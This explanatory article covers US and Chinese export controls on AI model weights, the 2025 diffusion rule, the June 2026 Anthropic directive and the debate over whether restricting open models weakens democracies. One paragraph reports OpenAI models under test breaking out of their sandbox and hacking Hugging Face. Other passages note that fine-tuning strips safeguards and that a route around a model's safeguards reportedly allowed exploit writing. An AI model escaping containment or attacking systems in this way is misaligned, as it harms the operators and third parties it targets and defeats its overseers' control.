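# Export Controls on AI Model Weights and the Claim That Restricting Open Models Weakens Democracies

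## What are model weights, and what does an export control do to them?

Export controls on AI model weights require a company to get a government licence before it sends the weights, the trained core of an advanced AI model, abroad or, in some cases, shows them to a foreigner at home. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the US Commerce Department wrote such a rule in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. The Chinese government published its own draft rule in October 2026. Both governments have had to decide what to do about developers who give their weights away to anyone. Opponents of limits on open models argue that only law-abiding countries would obey them, which would leave open models to authoritarian states, above all China. Supporters answer that publishing the weights arms those same states, along with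 everyone else.

### The weights file

A modern AI model is a program made up almost entirely of arithmetic. Text enters as numbers, the program multiplies and adds them through many layers, and the numbers that come out stand for the next piece of text. The arrangement of these steps is called the architecture, and it is often public. The weights are the numbers by which the program multiplies its input. They start out more or less random. In training, an algorithm runs enormous quantities of data through the model, checks how good the output is and adjusts the weights a little, repeating this until the output is useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces most US export controls, gives a similar account in its January 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS concludes that a rival who obtains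 the architecture and the code, but not the weights, has a program that produces meaningless output.

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice another word for weights), according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single external hard drive. Running a model of that size takes a rack of expensive chips, but storing or sending it does not. Training costs the most by far. BIS wrote that training the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more.

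### What a downloader can do

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive answers. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. The journalist Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that a developer can release weights without the training data and without unrestricted rights to modify or redistribute the model. A fully open-source release adds the training code and the data, or at least a description good enough to rebuild the data, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share everything. The Allen Institute for AI has released its OLMo models this way. Most well-known "open" models are only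 open-weight, but people in the policy debate often write "open source" when they mean open weights.

An API customer sends every request to the developer's servers, so the developer can log or refuse requests, change the model or end the service. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, says that on 12 June 2026 the company received a government directive and announced that it was switching off two of the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept access. Downloaders have to find their own chips, but they can run the model offline, the developer never sees their requests, and nobody can recall their copy.

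A downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so it usually needs far less data and computing than the original training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of translation, where small firms have built many of the leading applications on open-weight models. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards with which developers try to make a model refuse, say, to help with a nerve agent. BIS judged such safeguards easier to remove for someone who holds the weights. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but they can inspect the training examples and reject a job.

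Distillation can transfer a model's abilities to another model without access to its weights. A student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. For example, a start-up that wants a small model that is good at tax questions could write 50,000 of them, send them to a strong closed model through its API, and fine-tune its own small model on the questions and answers. The student would then answer tax questions much as the teacher does, but would probably be no better at chemistry than before. The teacher's weights never leave its developer's servers, so a rule that covers only the weights file does not restrict distillation.

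### Why regulators count operations

A regulator who wants to control only the strongest models needs a way to identify them. The common method is a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual figure is 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 useful operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 20,000 such chips would take about 58 days.

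The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance, arguing that for a given architecture, more training compute goes with a better model. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they know the figure before there is a model to benchmark. BIS did not set the threshold below 10^26 because weights of models under that level were already on servers around the world, and foreign sources also offered such models, so it thought controlling them would achieve nothing. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time. Government experts expected models at that scale to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

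Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because architectures and training methods change. BIS observed that closed developers' private algorithmic advances let them get more capability out of the same compute. A model below the threshold can therefore outperform one that crossed it a year or two earlier. Distillation makes compute even less reliable as a measure. Under the 2025 rule, fine-tuning counted towards the total but collecting and curating training data did not, and it is doubtful that the operations a teacher model spent generating a student's training data would have counted towards any model's total. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available. Shivam reports that the Chinese draft uses model size (two trillion parameters or more) and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards as well as compute (10^26 operations).

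### Listed items, licences and persons

Governments built export controls for things like machine tools, missile parts and computer chips. In the United States, the main rules for items with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, and under what code. The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence, and a suspect buyer or end use can also create a requirement. If one is required and no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS, which approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions. Since October 2022, for example, a US company has needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China.

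Commerce can also send a single company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The directive Anthropic received in June 2026 was one of these letters, though far broader than earlier ones.

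The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", which includes emailing a file to Paris or carrying it there on a laptop. The term also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the regulations treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Under *§ 734.15* (2016), reproduced by CustomsMobile, a release can occur through visual inspection that reveals the technology or through spoken or written exchanges about it. Stanford University's *Deemed Export* (2021), a guide for the university's researchers, adds hands-on practice under someone who knows the technology.

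Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an employer needs a licence to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States if sending it to that person's home country would require one. For example, if sending a manufacturing recipe to India would require a licence, a chip laboratory in California needs one before a colleague explains the recipe to an Indian citizen working there on a visa.

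The June 2026 directive applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it cut off Americans as well. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter was also new in treating access through an API as a release. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. On that view, a customer in Paris who uses a model remotely receives its answers but not the model itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how BIS also departed from this view for chips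 in November 2026, when it moved to restrict data centres that rent out advanced computing power to Chinese companies.

### Why a file fits badly

Chips are physical goods, so a smuggler has to get every one of them into the country. Officials can therefore ration chips, and in the 2025 rule they gave most countries a total allowance of computing power for 2025 to 2027. An allowance of weights would make no sense, because anyone with one copy can make a thousand more for the price of the disks. The owner may not even notice a theft, because the original stays in place when a thief copies it.

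The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that if someone diverted a set of weights even once, further spread would be difficult to prevent, and a terrorist organisation that got the file could have the model's full range of capabilities permanently. It therefore planned to refuse applications for most of the world by default, and it added computer-security requirements to the rule. The rule, as copied in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), required companies that stored controlled weights abroad to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could flow out. If an intruder could have extracted the weights through an interface in six months or less, the company had to restrict that interface to a well-defined API. Checking compliance is more a job for a security auditor than a customs officer, and it only makes sense if the developer wants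 to keep the weights secret.

### Guarding secret weights and forbidding publication

People use the phrase "export controls on model weights" for two quite different policies, and critics often attack one while supporters defend the other.

A control on secret weights requires a closed developer to get a licence before sending its weights abroad. The developer already has commercial reasons to guard them, so the rule reinforces what it would tend to do anyway. The rule hinders the developer when it wants to store copies in foreign data centres or give them to foreign partners, but ordinary users can still use the model through the API. The 2025 rule was a control of this kind, which put the weights of closed models above the threshold into a new category, ECCN 4E091. It did not cover published weights, in line with a general exclusion for published information in US export law.

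A ban on publication stops a developer from posting weights that it wants to give away. Nobody has a reliable way to post a file for Canadians and withhold it from Russians, so an export licence for open weights is in effect a licence to publish. If the licence is refused, users at home lose the file along with users abroad. BIS decided in 2025 that "for now" the benefits of publication exceeded the risks, citing small research groups that study safety and small companies with specialist knowledge that the big developers lack. China's draft comes closer to a ban on publication, or at least to a permit for it, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are known for releasing open weights. How close is uncertain. Shivam reports that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry has promised to clear open-source technology immediately on filing, but analysts do not yet know what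 that would mean in practice.

The claim that restriction weakens democracies is mainly about publishing weights, so someone who thinks open models serve democracies can still accept strict rules on closed ones. The fear that a foreign intelligence service will steal a closed model is a reason to guard its weights, but not by itself a reason to forbid publication.

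## What is the argument that restricting open models hurts democracies?

People who oppose limits on open models do not have to deny that hostile states download them. Their claim is a comparison. A limit would cost those states little, because they have other ways of getting a similar model, while developers and users in democracies would lose a good deal. Companies and officials usually put forward only parts of this disadvantage argument. Written out in full, it has five premises:

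1. Authoritarian states will obtain comparable models anyway, by stealing them, copying them or building their own.
2. Limits on open models therefore bind only the people who obey them, most of whom live in democracies.
3. Developers around the world will build on whichever open models exist.
4. The country that supplies those models gains influence over the people who use them.
5. Defenders at home, such as the staff who protect a hospital's computers, lose tools that attackers keep.

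The conclusion is that restricting open models costs democracies more than it costs authoritarian states.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion depends on the first two premises, because if a limit on publication kept a state from a capability it could get in no other way, the loss to that state might outweigh the limit's harms. But these premises show only that a limit would fail, and a rule can fail without doing much harm. The argument must also show that the limit would harm the democracies that impose it.

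Premises 3 and 4 together identify one harm to democracies, lost influence abroad. Both are needed, because if the whole world ran Chinese models and China gained nothing by it, democracies would not be much worse off. Premise 5 identifies a different harm, weaker defences. The argument needs only one of these harms, so refuting the claim about influence does not refute it. A more ordinary harm would also be enough, such as the one to small firms and safety researchers that BIS had in mind when it chose not to restrict published weights in 2025.

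The step from premise 1 to premise 2 depends on timing. Suppose an American company withholds a model and a Chinese laboratory matches it eight months later. The restriction has then constrained the Chinese state for eight months, and whether that matters depends on what a state could do in that time. In July 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, that the gap between American and Chinese models, or between closed and open ones, had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. A short gap supports the argument, but Chinese developers can currently study American open models and query American closed ones, and they might be further behind without that access.

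Premises 3 and 4 also assume that companies in authoritarian states will keep publishing strong models after companies in democracies stop. The assumption looked safe in July 2026, when China dominated the open-weight field, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. It has looked a little less safe since the Chinese government drafted its licensing rule in October.

### Theft, and building without permission

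Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave an early version of the argument in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, while Meta was releasing its Llama models as open weights. The blogger Hasnain reproduced the passage on China in a post of the same name. Responding to people who wanted American developers to close their models, Zuckerberg wrote that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make theft difficult.

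This supports premises 1 and 2, but only by showing that weights can be stolen. Companies could guard their weights better, and the 2025 rule would have forced some of them to. Theft also gives the weights to one intelligence service, while publication makes them available to every government, criminal group and hobbyist. Secrecy could therefore keep weights from people who cannot run a spying operation, even if it does not keep them from China.

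A state's own developers can also produce strong open models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 under severe American chip restrictions and presented as a rival to the leading closed models. Gomes concludes that one country's limits are unlikely to contain files that anyone can copy, and that demand would move to suppliers outside Western rules. The paper also supports premise 3. Few countries can train a strong model themselves, and only 30 host public cloud regions with the necessary chips, so for much of the world an open model is the most practical way to have an AI system under local control.

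The evidence that restriction merely moves demand elsewhere is weaker. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show people getting around restrictions, but they do not measure what happens when a government restricts open weights. Gomes also proposes building safeguards into chips so that authorities could check what runs on them, rather than leaving open models unsupervised.

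### Democratic and authoritarian AI

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) described a contest between American-led AI "built on democratic principles" and "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built by the Chinese Communist Party. The submission applies the reasoning of premise 2 to other laws. OpenAI wrote that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also wrote that China is "unlikely to respect" foreign copyright rules and probably has the same data already, so strict copyright would handicap American laboratories and give authors little protection. Applying the same reasoning to limits on publishing weights gives the disadvantage argument.

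OpenAI was more cautious about the weights themselves. It added "if any" when it mentioned controls on them, and asked that such controls balance protecting American intellectual property against spreading American models. It wanted the US government to aim for "winning diffusion", which meant getting as much of the world as possible to build on American systems, and it thought open models would help. But it also wanted to keep a three-tier scheme of countries, in which China and its allies would have no access to "democratic AI systems". The two proposals are hard to combine, since countries in all three tiers can get published weights.

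Premises 3 and 4 appear more plainly in OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which accompanied its release of two open-weight models that August. OpenAI called AI models "a form of soft power" and wrote that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow. It argued that strong open models would give "swing states" a reason to choose democratic AI over autocratic AI. It cited Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, as an example of how shared tools improve when many people work on them. But Linux is an awkward example for the claim about national influence, because it began as a student's project in Helsinki and few people would say it gave Finland much power over the world's servers.

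### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and reports followed that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with coordinating it. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to the full list in Microsoft's copy (Microsoft, 2026).

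The signatories make four main points. Open weights spread AI through the economy, because a start-up or a university can build on a strong model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They strengthen competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They give customers control, since a company that runs its own copy keeps its data and does not depend on one provider. They also help defenders, who need models comparable to the attackers' and benefit when many teams look for flaws. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

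The letter does not mention China or any other authoritarian state, and it does not claim that limits would fail to bind one. The closest it comes is a warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". The signatories' four points do not depend on anyone outside America building AI. Anyone who cites the letter as evidence that restrictions help Beijing therefore needs another source for premises 1 and 2.

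The letter clearly shares only the point about defenders with the disadvantage argument. An incident that same month illustrates this point. OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. The defenders needed an open model in this case, but a single incident cannot show whether attackers gain as much from open models. Closed developers could also fix this failure by giving vetted defenders a model that refuses less.

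### What the signatories sell

Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, so the people who run open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit sells software tools built on other companies' models, so it gains when those models are cheap and easy to customise. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

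Meta's enthusiasm for open models has varied with its position in the market. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company needed to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta then released some models openly and kept others closed. On 10 August 2026 it released a family of small open models and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

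OpenAI's signature is the hardest to explain. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written on X that a world dominated by open weights could end in "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. An OpenAI spokesperson nevertheless told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". Forlini guesses that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer, after seeing Washington force Anthropic's models off the market in June.

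This makes the 270 signatures weaker evidence than they look. It doesn't make the signatories' points false, and a reader can check the claims about competition and defence without knowing who gains from them.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the company's website opposing a ban on open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

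Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for extreme repression of its own people. The danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights. The worst model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army for drones and the security ministry for surveillance. If that is right, an argument about who supplies the world's open models doesn't address the biggest threat to democracies.

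Amodei also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with unintended goals. Open-weight models may pose greater risks of this kind than closed ones, because their developers cannot monitor or recall them. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

The statement recommends three measures instead. First, the United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and should crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips, so Amodei concludes that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones. Second, governments should stop industrial-scale distillation, which takes far less computing than training from scratch. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Third, every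 sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testing would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate out of self-interest, at least on biological weapons.

This is in effect a reply to premise 1, where "anyway" implies that an authoritarian state keeps its routes to a comparable model. If those routes depend on American chips and the outputs of American models, governments can narrow them, so the premise depends partly on policy. Zuckerberg agrees about the chips. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he writes that export controls on silicon have slowed foreign laboratories and should continue. He also calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and warns that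 a policy delaying American releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead. But if months matter that much, holding China back by a few months would have some value too, and it becomes harder to maintain, as he did in 2024, that closing models would only hurt America. Zuckerberg could answer that customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but not the transfer of a file. He makes a similar point about biological weapons, where he expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge.

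Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation would protect only closed models, a limit he does not discuss in his statement. If an American company publishes the weights of a frontier model, a Chinese laboratory can distil it on its own machines without an account with that company. Anyone who thinks distillation matters as much as Amodei does therefore has a reason to worry about American open releases at the frontier. Zuckerberg avoids this problem by rejecting the crackdown, and wants the law to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

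Amodei disagrees outright with the letter on premise 5. He accepts that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he does not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Defence is easier in software, where people can sometimes find and patch a flaw the same day, and the letter's case for defence is almost entirely about software. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem. He would change course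 if harmful examples began to appear, which is reasonable for small harms but a poor policy if the first example is a pandemic.

### Whether Anthropic is protecting its business

Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to good free ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, has accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* sets out the charge in more detail, describing how a large laboratory invokes safety and China to win rules that only large laboratories can afford to follow, which pushes out open developers. Lawfare repeated a claim by one unnamed source close to the administration that leading laboratories or their allies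 lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. This is weak evidence, and the claim does not single out Anthropic.

Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says that this was never his goal. His public opposition to a ban counts in his favour, since Anthropic would profit from one. The charge of self-interest is stronger against mandatory testing, which could keep a developer from releasing a model if it cannot pay for the tests or build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Such exemptions would help a university laboratory but not a company that gives away models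 as strong as Anthropic's, which are the models that threaten Anthropic's income.

### Three policies under one name

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three policies as one.

The disadvantage argument applies best to a ban on publication, because all five premises are relevant to it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly asked for such a ban.

A ban on the use of Chinese models would stop American companies from running models such as Kimi K3, which makes it closer to an import ban than an export control. Forlini says its aims are to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep America's lead. Premise 1 is irrelevant here because China already has the model, but the ban would still do harm at home. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". People in other countries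 could keep building on Chinese models, so the ban would do little to reduce any influence China gains from supplying them. Amodei and Zuckerberg both oppose it, though they disagree about much else.

The third policy is testing before release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that any model, including Chinese open-weight models, could have to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it enters the American market. Sacks calls a regulator that runs such tests "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. He says it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". His objection applies premise 2 to testing instead of a ban.

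Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content. Those rules show that China regulates AI, but not that it would delay the release of its strongest models for safety testing. Just Security's version addresses Sacks's objection better, because a Chinese model would face the same wait before American companies could use it, though it would be freely available everywhere else.

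Testing can also lead to a ban on openly releasing a particular model. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Examiners who found that a model could help someone make a pathogen would have to assume that anyone who downloaded it could remove its refusals. They might then forbid the open release but allow access to the same model through an API.

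## Which controls has the United States placed on model weights?

The United States has never required a licence to publish model weights. Its only general control on weights covered closed models, and the government dropped it two days before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further with a single company by restricting who could use two of its models, but reversed itself within three weeks.

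### Monitoring or licensing, 2023 to 2024

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, took on the study. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332.

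In May 2024, before the result was known, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House introduced the ENFORCE Act (*Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act*; U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). It would have let the president require Americans, wherever they were, to get a licence before exporting a "covered" AI system, including its weights. A system was covered if it performed well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so, regardless of the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such tasks were helping people to build weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control by deception. The bill had no compute threshold, and Commerce would have had a year to write a more lasting definition.

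The bill could have applied to open models. American export rules exclude published information, but the bill allowed licence requirements for "items that are not subject to control under this subchapter", which seems to include weights that a developer wants to post online. The test of foreseeable modification also fits open models well, since anyone can fine-tune them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to Open States, a legislation tracker that lists no later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

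NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 30 July 2024. The report judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. For example, an open model adds little risk if a closed chatbot or a textbook gives the same help with a pathogen. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) advised the government not to restrict current models and to watch for new risks.

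NTIA wanted the government to support research, encourage audits, track how long open models take to match closed ones, and keep the option of restricting access if the risks grew. It admitted that proof of a dangerous capability might arrive only after developers had released models that have it, which is too late for an open model. NTIA mentioned Mixtral 8x7B, whose weights Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Monitoring therefore works best if closed models reach a dangerous capability first and open ones follow slowly enough for the government to act. Under Lambert's July 2026 estimate, the government would have three to five months.

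### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but the law firm Steptoe, in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), described it as the first attempt to put export controls on AI model weights. The rule placed weights in a new category, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so the rule treated weights as know-how rather than as software, which has the letter D.

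The category covered the weights of any unpublished model whose training took 10^26 operations or more. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

A company needed a licence to send such weights to any foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to approve applications for 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and to refuse them by default for everyone else. Under an exception, a company with its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies could keep copies abroad without a licence if it met the security requirements, except in Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. These companies also did not need licences for their own foreign employees, so a Chinese citizen could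 keep working with controlled weights at a laboratory in San Francisco.

Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad if the data centre that trained them used advanced chips subject to American export rules. It warned American cloud companies about a possible loophole, in which a foreign firm's American subsidiary rents chips in the United States, trains a model above the threshold and sends the weights to its parent abroad. BIS expected the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

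BIS wrote that the rule placed no new restrictions on using models remotely through apps and APIs, because the agency wanted foreign customers to benefit from the strongest models while the weights stayed in secure places. A company in Nairobi could have used a controlled model remotely in any way its developer allowed, but would have needed a licence to receive the weights.

### What the rule left out

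Published weights were exempt from the controls, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted them because publication benefited researchers and small companies, and because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that publication helped governments and independent researchers find a model's risks. But it promised to keep monitoring the issue, citing NTIA's findings.

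The exemption extended to closed models built on open ones. A company could download a published model, train it further and keep the result secret without bringing it under control, provided that the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a benchmark figure explained below, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25, but the higher number is in the control list itself.)

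The rules were stricter for distillation from a closed model. If models with unpublished weights generated the data for more than a tenth of a new model's training, the operations used to train the largest of those models counted towards the new model's total. A small model distilled from a closed model above the threshold could therefore need its own licence. Operations used to train models with published weights did not count.

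The last exemption was for closed models weaker than the best open one. An exporter had to identify the most advanced published model using a combination of common benchmarks, then calculate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. The law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) that exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. For their own classifications, they could rely on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

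Suppose that an American company has three closed models, trained with 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10^26 operations. Matching the best open model in the world would take 0.8 × 10^26 operations, which is below the ordinary threshold, so all three of the company's models are controlled. Then a developer publishes a better open model, which would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match by published methods. The company can now send its two smaller models abroad without a licence, but the largest stays controlled. The limit on further training of open models also rises to a quarter of 4 × 10^26, which is 10^26.

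The new open model could come from any country, so a release by a Chinese company would have freed American closed models from the controls just as an American release would. BIS reasoned that if everyone can download the best open model, nobody who wants to do harm has a reason to steal a weaker closed one. BIS thereby accepted a version of the first premise of the disadvantage argument, that an authoritarian state would get a comparable model anyway. But the argument assumes this in advance, while BIS applied it to one model at a time and only after a comparable model was public.

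The exemption was flawed because it compared operations rather than abilities. BIS itself thought that closed developers got more out of the same compute, so the model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations might have outperformed the new open model and still been exempt, even though it would have been worth stealing. The reliance on published methods also had odd results. If the open developer had used a secret shortcut and needed only 0.5 × 10^26 operations, the cut-off would still have been 4 × 10^26, since nobody else knew the shortcut. If the developer had published the shortcut with the weights, the cut-off might have been 0.5 × 10^26, and the release would have exempted no closed models. Publishing it a month later would not have lowered the cut-off, because BIS wrote that the number should not fall as algorithms improved.

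### Eighteen months on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. These complaints fit the limits on chips better than the control on weights, which affected a handful of developers and did not apply to open models. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models.

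Rescinding a regulation requires a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and BIS did not publish one at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* that the regulations therefore had not changed, though BIS had told its enforcement staff to ignore the new parts. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for 18 months, so developers above the threshold had a legal duty that the government had promised not to enforce.

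### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing the most advanced models. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. According to Mayer Brown, which cites public reporting, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which could be used to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic said the government gave it no specific details of the concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

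CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to comply. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and that their contracts gave them no remedy. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government to have the directive set aside.

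On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter made no exemptions for Fable 5, which many ordinary customers were waiting for. The government lifted the control on Fable 5 late on 30 June, according to *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026).

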